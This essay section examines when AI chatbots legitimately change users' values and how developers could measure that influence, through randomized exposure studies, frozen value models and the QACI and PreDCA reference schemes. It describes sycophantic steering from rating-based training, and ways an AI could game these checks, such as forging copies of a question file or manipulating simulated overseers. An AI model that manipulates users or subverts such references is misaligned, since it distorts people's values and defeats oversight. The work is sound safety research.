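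Suppose he does ask in middle age. His younger self determined his future, and his older self can't redirect it. Considering how much "the self" controlled the process doesn't help, because the younger and older selves disagree about which of them is "the self".

The document restricts only what he does with the land and leaves him free to change his mind about socialism. An AI assistant could limit that freedom too, if a young idealist told it to steer him away from any book or friend that could weaken his convictions. He would have chosen the process freely but would gradually lose the ability to leave it, so the process would meet one part of Ammann's criterion and fail the other.

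If a change in values were legitimate only when people had a way out, becoming a parent would be illegitimate, because nobody can undo it. Without that requirement, though, a cult could legitimately change its recruits' values as long as they knew what they were signing. Ammann accepts that the requirement would also normally make it illegitimate to press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, however good the result.

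The encyclopedia entry describes a more modest approach, which the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested for life-changing decisions in general. People can take smaller steps and keep a way back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The idealist's assistant might keep following his instruction for a month after he asks to withdraw it, so that a bad week wouldn't end the instruction but a real change of mind still would.

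Small steps can also be dangerous, because together they can change a person's values even if no single step does. The entry points out that nobody is transformed by smiling at a stranger, or by having coffee and then dinner with them, but decades later the relationship may have changed everything the person cares about. Being able to end each conversation with a chatbot gives someone some control over how the conversations change their values, but only if they can see where the changes are heading.

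### What the earlier self can't know

If control is hard to assess, a developer could ask people, before the system can influence them, whether they would accept a change.

People may not know enough to judge whether a change in their values is legitimate. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines Dracula offering you the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you try. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches you something you can learn only by having it and changes what you care about. Having a child is the main real-life example. Before the change, you can't tell what your new life would be like, and you would judge it by standards it may replace.

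Paul's critics think people can know more than this. According to the encyclopedia entry, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped look after a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that everyone who has looked into is glad they did, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems reasonable to look. Paul replies that you would then be choosing because other people were glad, rather than because of what the experience would be like for you.

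A more serious weakness of the box as a model of AI influence is that all the testimony comes from people who have already looked. They would say the same thing if the box worked by making people love it. Paul raises this worry about the vampires, since the bite may have twisted their desires.

On Agnes Callard's account of *aspiration*, the earlier self can have some authority without knowing everything. Aspiration is the gradual effort to acquire a value that one only partly grasps. In a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that people who decide to become parents imagine parenthood, read about it and spend time with other people's children, so they don't choose blindly. Callard calls their reasons *proleptic*, meaning provisional and directed towards a value the person can't yet fully appreciate. Daniel has a reason of this kind for going to another concert.

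Callard's account of aspiration is meant to solve a puzzle set out in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018). If my new values follow from my old ones, I am only working out what I already believed. If they don't, the change seems to be something that happens to me rather than something I do. Callard answers that the old values can be connected to the new ones as a goal. The aspirant is trying to become someone who can see what is good about the new values, rather than deducing them from the old ones. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard treats a liberal arts education as a prime example.

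A student can't approve in advance of everything a good teacher will lead them to value, but can choose to be taught. This suggests asking the earlier self about the process more than the result, but that test is incomplete. When a friend's death changes what Alice wants from life, the change may still be legitimate even though she hasn't aspired to anything. A recruit to Elsa's cult may also sincerely sense that something valuable lies ahead.

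### What the later self's approval proves

The later self at least knows what the new life is like. But people may approve of a life because they have adjusted to it. Philosophers call preferences that people have fitted to the options open to them *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a classic study of the problem, takes its title from Aesop's fable about a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour.

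The literature's more troubling examples involve injustice. A woman who grew up where women had no careers may sincerely say she never wanted one. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and how much they obey or speak up for themselves. If developers tested a model against those preferences, it could score well by predicting that people will settle for little.

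Later approval can be uninformative even when nobody has been treated unjustly. The encyclopedia entry discusses deaf children whose parents must decide about a cochlear implant, usually before the child is three. A child who gets one may grow up in the hearing world and be glad of it, but the same child without one might grow up in a deaf community and be equally glad. Since the child might sincerely approve either way, that approval can't show that the parents chose correctly. The entry raises the same objection to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for nudges, which is whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". Passing this test proves little if the nudge changes how people judge.

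Still, it would be arrogant to dismiss every preference that people have adapted to their circumstances. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many are rational. Someone who can no longer climb mountains and comes to love gardening needn't be deceiving themselves. One way to sort these cases is to remove the circumstance that produced the preference and see whether the preference survives. If the fox still doesn't want the grapes once it can reach them, its preference deserves more respect.

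### Accurate information and reflection

Another approach is to look at what the AI did to change someone's mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *manipulation* as influencing people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with *rational persuasion*, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Telling Alice about her brother's medicine is rational persuasion. If the AI soothes her because training rewarded soothing, that looks more like manipulation, even though nobody has told her anything false.

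*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, uses a similar idea in its scoring. An assistant loses 10 points for repeating a user's false statement as fact and 7 for leaving it uncorrected. It loses 5 points for directly pressing users to abandon a value they have stated and 3 for subtler steering, which includes raising counterarguments they didn't ask for. To score well, an assistant should therefore volunteer factual corrections but not objections to users' values.

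That is a sensible precaution for a system that talks to millions of people, but it is a poor definition of legitimacy. Good friends sometimes raise objections that nobody asked for, and many people are later grateful for them. An assistant can also steer someone just by choosing which facts to mention.

*Constructive Alignment* combines several criteria. Kanwal and Tran would let an AI pursue a person's well-being only by policies that meet conditions of the following kinds:

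- *Inner coherence*: the AI shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's passing wants, goals, identity and deeper values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of some period, the person shouldn't look back on what happened with more than a set amount of dissatisfaction.
- *Bounded influence*: the AI should stay within the cap, described earlier, on how far people's preferences move from a baseline.
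- *Epistemic integrity*: the expected error in the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences shouldn't grow. This doesn't cover moral disagreement.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Coherence and endorsement offer little protection against a thorough conversion. Kanwal and Tran measure incoherence by adding up the disagreement between a person's levels of preference over time, with an option to count later conflict for less:

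total conflict = sum over steps t of [γᵗ × disagreement at step t]

Suppose someone is torn between forgiving a friend and a deeper commitment to honesty, and the disagreement is 0.4 a day (an invented figure). Over ten days, with γ set to 1, the total is 4. If an AI persuades them after two days to stop caring about honesty, the total is 0.8. Someone who has lost the value entirely is also unlikely to regret losing it.

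The limit on influence would stop this, but it would also stop an AI from helping someone out of an addiction. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where a person's present course involves addiction, violence or discrimination. They also suggest that an educational system could use a human tutor as its baseline. They leave the baseline, the limits and the measures of disagreement open, so whoever uses the framework has to choose them.

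### One lie, several verdicts

The criteria can conflict when applied to an ordinary conversation. Suppose Nadia's friend Tom missed her birthday dinner and said he was ill, when in fact he had lost his job and couldn't face anyone. Nadia rates the wrongness of the lie 7 on a scale from 1 to 9. She tells a chatbot that honesty matters a great deal to her and asks what to do. It says that people often hide a job loss out of shame, and asks whether she has ever told a lie like that. She has, and by the end of the conversation she rates Tom's lie 4 and has become more lenient about such lies in general.

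Everything the chatbot told Nadia was true, but it didn't ask whether Tom had lied to her before, and he had done so twice. The chatbot's developers had trained it partly on users' ratings, which favoured comforting answers, but Nadia doesn't know that. A month before the conversation, she had told her sister that she never wanted to become someone who makes excuses for liars. Two weeks after the conversation, she is glad to have calmed down.

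| Criterion | Is the change legitimate? | What could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Partly: she began the conversation and could have ended it, but didn't know which way the chatbot leaned | Knowing about the lean beforehand |
| Earlier self's endorsement | No: she didn't want to become more lenient | Having asked for help to be more forgiving |
| Later self's endorsement | Yes: she is glad | Regretting it later |
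| No false information | Yes | Discovering that the chatbot had made something up |
| Full information and reflection | Not yet: she hasn't considered the earlier lies | Considering them and still rating this one 4 |
| *Constructive Alignment* | It depends on the baseline and the limit on influence | Choosing a different baseline |

The result in the last row depends on the baseline. If Nadia would still have rated the lie 7 without the chatbot, the chatbot's influence is 3 points. If the baseline is a talk with a thoughtful friend, who would have brought her down to 5, the influence is 1 point. With a limit of 2 points, the conversation fails against the first baseline and passes against the second. It probably meets the remaining conditions, since she has no regrets, no new false beliefs and less conflict between loyalty and honesty, and she can still change her mind. Under Sharma and colleagues'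 coding rule, the conversation also wouldn't count as distortion, because she hasn't disowned her new view.

These disagreements affect the result of the check. If Nadia's new view has authority, a value model that predicts 4 for her is right and one that predicts 7 is wrong. If it doesn't, the reverse is true.

Somebody could test two of the objections by reminding Nadia of Tom's earlier lies and telling her how the developers trained the chatbot. If she still rated the lie 4, those objections would be much weaker. Her remark to her sister would still be an objection, but she made it before she knew why Tom had lied, and people are entitled to find that a principle was harsher than they had realised. In that case her new view would be the better choice of reference, though her earlier self might never have agreed.

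How much care this requires depends on how much influence the system has. Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should grow with that influence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise proposes that the more power an AI has over people's preferences, the stronger the case for telling them about it, letting them contest and reverse its effects, and measuring their well-being independently. One comforting answer about Tom may need little scrutiny, but if the same chatbot makes millions of people slightly more lenient about lying, it is changing the standard by which they judge its honesty.

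## What kinds of check could detect or withstand influence?

Someone who knows Nadia can remind her of Tom's earlier lies, but a developer with millions of users can't look into every change of mind. The developer can instead collect judgements that the system has had little or no chance to affect, and compare users' answers with them.

### Answers recorded before deployment

The easiest method is to ask people a fixed set of questions before the system's release and store their answers. Nothing the system does afterwards can change those answers. If the same people answer differently a year later, either their views have changed or their answers are noisy.

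The noise can be large. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time. Suppose Alice does so 10% of the time, and a developer compares one answer from this January with one from the next. The two differ whenever exactly one of them is a departure:

chance that the answers differ = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

Almost a fifth of her verdicts would seem to have changed even though her values hadn't. Asking each question several times helps. So does looking at a model's average agreement with people, because noise lowers that average by about the same amount in both years.

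Stored answers can't show why people's views changed. For example, a developer who had recorded support for same-sex marriage at its peak would see the later decline whether or not chatbots contributed to it.

Who asks the questions also matters. Armstrong warns that a capable system could use ambiguous wording or choose hypothetical cases to steer people toward particular answers. His example is the trolley problem. In one version, someone pulls a lever that diverts a train onto one person, and in the other, someone pushes a person in front of the train. The cases are formally similar, but people tend to react to them differently, so a system could get either answer about sacrificing one person by choosing which case to present. People should therefore choose the questions, their order and the respondents before the launch, and keep the answers out of the training data.

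### Users and non-users

To find out whether a chatbot changed people's values, a developer needs to compare its users with people who went without it. Suppose the developer randomly gives some volunteers access for a year and asks the rest to do without. Everyone judges the same everyday situations at the start and end of the year. The developer also freezes a copy of the learned value model at launch and counts how often the copy's predictions match people's judgments.

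| Agreement with the frozen model | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 80% | 88% |
| Non-users | 80% | 79% |

Without the chatbot, agreement would probably have fallen by a point, as it did among non-users. The effect of exposure is therefore:

(88 − 80) − (79 − 80) = 9 percentage points

The model was slightly out of date, and the users had moved towards it. A developer who saw only the first row might instead think the model was better than expected.

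The model must be frozen for this comparison so that any change in agreement comes from people. If the developer had retrained it during the year, the same gap would show that the two groups had diverged, but not whether the users had moved towards the model or retraining had moved the model towards the users. The developer can keep updating the chatbot itself, as long as the test uses the old copy of the value model. The result then describes the combined effect of all the chatbot versions people used.

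Nine points is also a net figure. Out of every 100 verdicts, the chatbot might have moved 12 towards the model's predictions and 3 away from them. If it had moved 12 each way, agreement wouldn't have changed, even though the chatbot had influenced 24 verdicts. The developer should therefore also compare the two groups' answers to each question without using the model.

Large effects are fairly easy to detect. If people's individual agreement with the model has a standard deviation of 15 points (another invented figure), 400 people in each group give a margin of error of about 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 1 point from the final answers alone, the developer would need about 3,500 people in each group. A shift of 1 point may be worth detecting if the chatbot has a hundred million users.

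The greater difficulty is keeping the non-users unexposed. Some will use the chatbot anyway. If a quarter of them do, and it affects them as much as it affects the users, then their 79% is an average of 88% for that quarter and 76% for everyone else. The real effect is 12 points, but the comparison finds 9. Non-users also talk to users. If that were their only exposure, and they picked up a third of the effect from friends and colleagues, the 9 points would be two thirds of a real effect of 13.5. Other companies' chatbots cause a similar problem if they push people in the same direction. All this exposure makes the chatbot look less influential than it is, and it increases as more people use AI.

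A developer could reduce the leaks by assigning whole towns or schools to the same group, so that most of a person's friends are in it too. This takes many more participants, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. Releasing a product in stages, with the order of towns chosen at random, avoids asking anyone to give up something they already have. But the comparison ends when the last town gets access, and a chatbot that is already available everywhere can't be released this way.

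Even in a careful experiment, the control group may be partly exposed to AI influence. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the comparison group read an AI-written text, so the result leaves out any influence the text itself had.

Companies already run experiments that resemble this one. Meta randomly assigned people to different versions of its chatbot when it tested training on hearts, and OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small share of users before the full release. Both companies looked at how people reacted to the chatbot. Asking the same people a few dozen moral questions some weeks later would show whether one version changes their moral views more than another. This wouldn't detect influence that all the versions share, since everyone in such a trial uses a chatbot.

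The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised in 2025 examine what the chatbot says, and a developer can't infer from that how far people's views will move. Rules against manipulating users have the same limitation. The assistants that Rahman and colleagues tested had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any values, but people's priorities still shifted.

Even if the 9 points are real, the developer can't tell from them whether to be pleased. If the frozen model had predicted that Alice would forgive her brother, her agreement with it would rise by the same amount whether the chatbot had told her about his medicine or had just worn down her objections.

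### Predicting unaided change in recommender systems

Without an unexposed group, a developer can try to calculate what people would have become. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, attempted this for the systems that choose what appears in a feed. They wanted to know, before a new recommender was released, how it would change people.

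The researchers trained a neural network on records of what past recommenders had shown people and what those people chose. The network learned to infer someone's current preferences and predict how they would develop. They could then simulate people over time under a recommender that nobody had used yet, and again under one that picked items at random.

The researchers used a random recommender as a substitute for having no recommender. Ideally, they would have compared each person with a version of themselves who could see and take in everything available, but nobody can collect that data. Random selection at least removes the recommender's control over what people see.

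Real preferences are not directly observable, so the researchers tested the method on artificial users whose true preferences they knew. They designed the simulation so that users in some regions of preference space chose more predictably, which made those users more profitable to serve. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, scored under three sets of preferences. The penalised recommender was trained to score well under all three.

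| Whose preferences give the score | Maximises immediate engagement | Maximises long-term engagement | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users as they were at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users as they were at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users as they would have been with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company normally sees the measure in the first row, and the long-term recommender scores best of the three on it. The last row shows that this recommender had led people to choose things they would otherwise have disliked. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

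Those scores use the artificial users' true preferences. A company would have to use the neural network's estimates instead, and these still ranked the recommenders correctly. But they put the lowest figure for the long-term recommender at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09, which would have hidden how bad that recommender was.

Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the results would carry over to real people, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. The method also needs an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences, which the researchers had to supply. Random items also have effects of their own. In the simulation, people's preferences drifted under the random recommender too, but in a different direction than under the other recommenders.

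In their later paper on DR-MDPs, Carroll and colleagues treat this approach as a version of the natural-shift objective, which doesn't protect Derek. They also advise more caution about influence where "doing nothing" is especially hard to define. Chatbots are such a case. Although a feed of random videos still functions as a feed, we would learn little about life without a chatbot by studying one that gave random answers.

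### Asking again after a break

Some influence wears off, and a developer can find out how much by asking people to stop using the system for a while before they answer again. Suppose the users in the worked example give up the chatbot for a month, and their agreement with the frozen model falls from 88% to 83% while the non-users stay at 79%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 4, so 5 points were temporary.

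The non-users also have to answer the questionnaire again. Asking people to reflect on their values can shift the priorities they report, according to research that Rahman and colleagues cite, so the questionnaire may have changed both groups' answers.

It is hard to say how long the break should be. The shift in priorities that those researchers observed had almost disappeared by the next task, while opinions in the persuasion experiments took months to drift most of the way back. The researchers also cite an experiment without AI in which the effects of a single 30-minute exercise on people's values were still detectable four weeks later. A month's break would therefore remove the effect of what a conversation has just brought to mind, but not all the effects of deliberate persuasion.

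People also drop out of studies. In the kidney study, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions, even though they didn't have to give anything up. The people who rely most on a chatbot may be the first to leave a study in which they have to stop using it, and they may also be the people the chatbot has influenced most.

A person who still holds a view after a break from the AI may have good reason to hold it, or may have been thoroughly converted. If the view fades, that doesn't prove the influence was bad, since people forget good arguments too. And if someone talks to a chatbot every day, a shift that would fade within a month of stopping may persist.

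### Asking people about the change itself

None of these comparisons shows whether people wanted to change. A developer can ask them, once before they use the system and once afterwards. Beforehand, the developer might ask Nadia, "If you became more forgiving of lies after talking with this chatbot, should it go by your new view?" Afterwards, the developer would show her the old answer next to the new one, tell her how the company trained the chatbot, and ask which answer she stands by.

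There are four possible results.

| | Later self stands by the new view | Later self rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier self accepts the change** | Good reason to use the new view | The change turned out worse than she expected, so the old view is safer |
| **Earlier self objects to it** | Growth, or a thorough conversion | Good reason to discard the new view |

The method works well for changes that people come to regret and for influence that they reject once they learn of it. It works badly for the bottom left cell, which includes Bob after the conspiracy theories and Diana after a few weeks of exercise.

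The non-users could help with those cases, because they started with the same range of views and lived through the same year without the chatbot's influence. Suppose the developer gives some of them a plain summary, checked by people, of the relevant facts from users' conversations and anything important the chatbot left out. If their agreement with the frozen model rises from 79% to 86%, then facts alone can produce most of the 9-point gap, and the users' new views look much more like learning. If it stays at 79%, something else about the conversations moved the users, such as flattery or a slanted choice of facts. Whoever writes the summary has some influence too, but the developer can have several people with different views each write one and see whether the results differ.

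The main difficulty is in the first interview. A developer can't foresee every way people might change, and people who would object to a particular change will still say yes to a general question such as "Should the chatbot respect your future views?" Specific questions are better, but nobody will answer hundreds of them. They may also change the values they ask about, since someone who has just imagined becoming more forgiving may already be a little more forgiving.

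### References fixed before the AI existed

Some researchers have looked for a reference that even an extremely capable AI could not influence. Their proposals are goals for an AI to pursue rather than tests of a learned value model, but they all rely on the fact that an AI can't change what happened before it was switched on.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gave an early version. *Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a way of finding the right values instead of listing them. Here, the AI infers a mathematical model of a particular person from a long record that the person produced. It then considers what values this simulated person would settle on in an imaginary environment, with enormous computing power and as much time as they needed, and adopts those values. Frightening or flattering the real person would gain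 the AI nothing, because the real person's later opinions don't count.

Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves the hard part to imaginary people. It doesn't specify how to get from someone's present values to better ones, and it assumes that an AI can already simulate a human being accurately. Christiano could reply that somebody with centuries to think is better placed than we are to work out how to improve on present values, but we would then be trusting an answer we couldn't check.

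The protection against influence isn't complete either. With that much computing power, the simulated person might predict what the AI will do and take it into account. An AI that foresaw this could choose its behaviour so that the simulated person picks an easier goal. The simulated person can avoid this by refusing to think about the AI, if they realise they should.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance* (PreDCA) uses real people instead. The AI looks for its *precursors*, meaning agents that could have prevented it from ever running, and works out which of them are human. It then infers what those humans were trying to achieve and helps them achieve it. If the AI later changes Bob, the changed Bob isn't a precursor, because he exists only because of what the AI did. So turning him into a conspiracy theorist wouldn't change the AI's goal.

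Even a cat could have prevented the AI from running by chewing through the power cable, so the method needs a classifier that reliably picks out the humans. Kosoy had no concrete plan for one and expected it to need help from outside computer science. The method also assumes that each person's behaviour reveals a reasonably definite set of goals. There is reason to doubt this, since the Americans' views on foreign journalists depended on which question they were asked first, though Kosoy thinks such ambiguities can probably be resolved, arbitrarily if necessary. And once the AI is confident that it has identified the right people and their goals, it will defer to them only as far as those goals require. If Alice later changed her mind for a good reason, the AI would listen only if her earlier values required it.

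The *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) relies on a particular event in the past. In Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, the event begins when somebody creates a computer file, the "question", before the AI's launch. For example, a researcher might receive the file on a Monday and save a reply on the Friday. The file's contents hardly matter, since its purpose is to mark a place and time that the AI can find. The AI then works out what the reply would have been if the file had contained a different question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. It picks an action that scores highly by the method in that imagined reply. In the reply, the researcher can also put further questions to other imagined versions of the same week, and so in effect has much longer than five days.

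An AI can't go back and persuade the researcher, but it might fill the world with copies of the question file, each followed by a reply that suits the AI, and then identify one of those as the original. Leake and Persson include safeguards against this. Their definition favours the matching event closest in time and requires the question to come before a second record, which people also make before the launch. Replies must carry a digital signature that people can make easily but that would take the AI too much computation to produce. The formal definition assumes that such a signature exists but doesn't construct one.

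If all this worked, the reference would withstand any later influence. It would also depend permanently on one researcher in one week, including that person's mistakes and whatever had already influenced them. Time to reflect would help only if reflection tended to correct those mistakes.

Another problem with using the scheme as a check is that only the AI would work out the imagined reply, so nobody could compare its answer with the truth. Developers could test a small part of the scheme by having the researcher answer some real questions before launch, hiding the replies from the AI, and seeing whether it predicts them. This test again relies on a reference recorded before deployment, and it covers only questions that somebody has answered.
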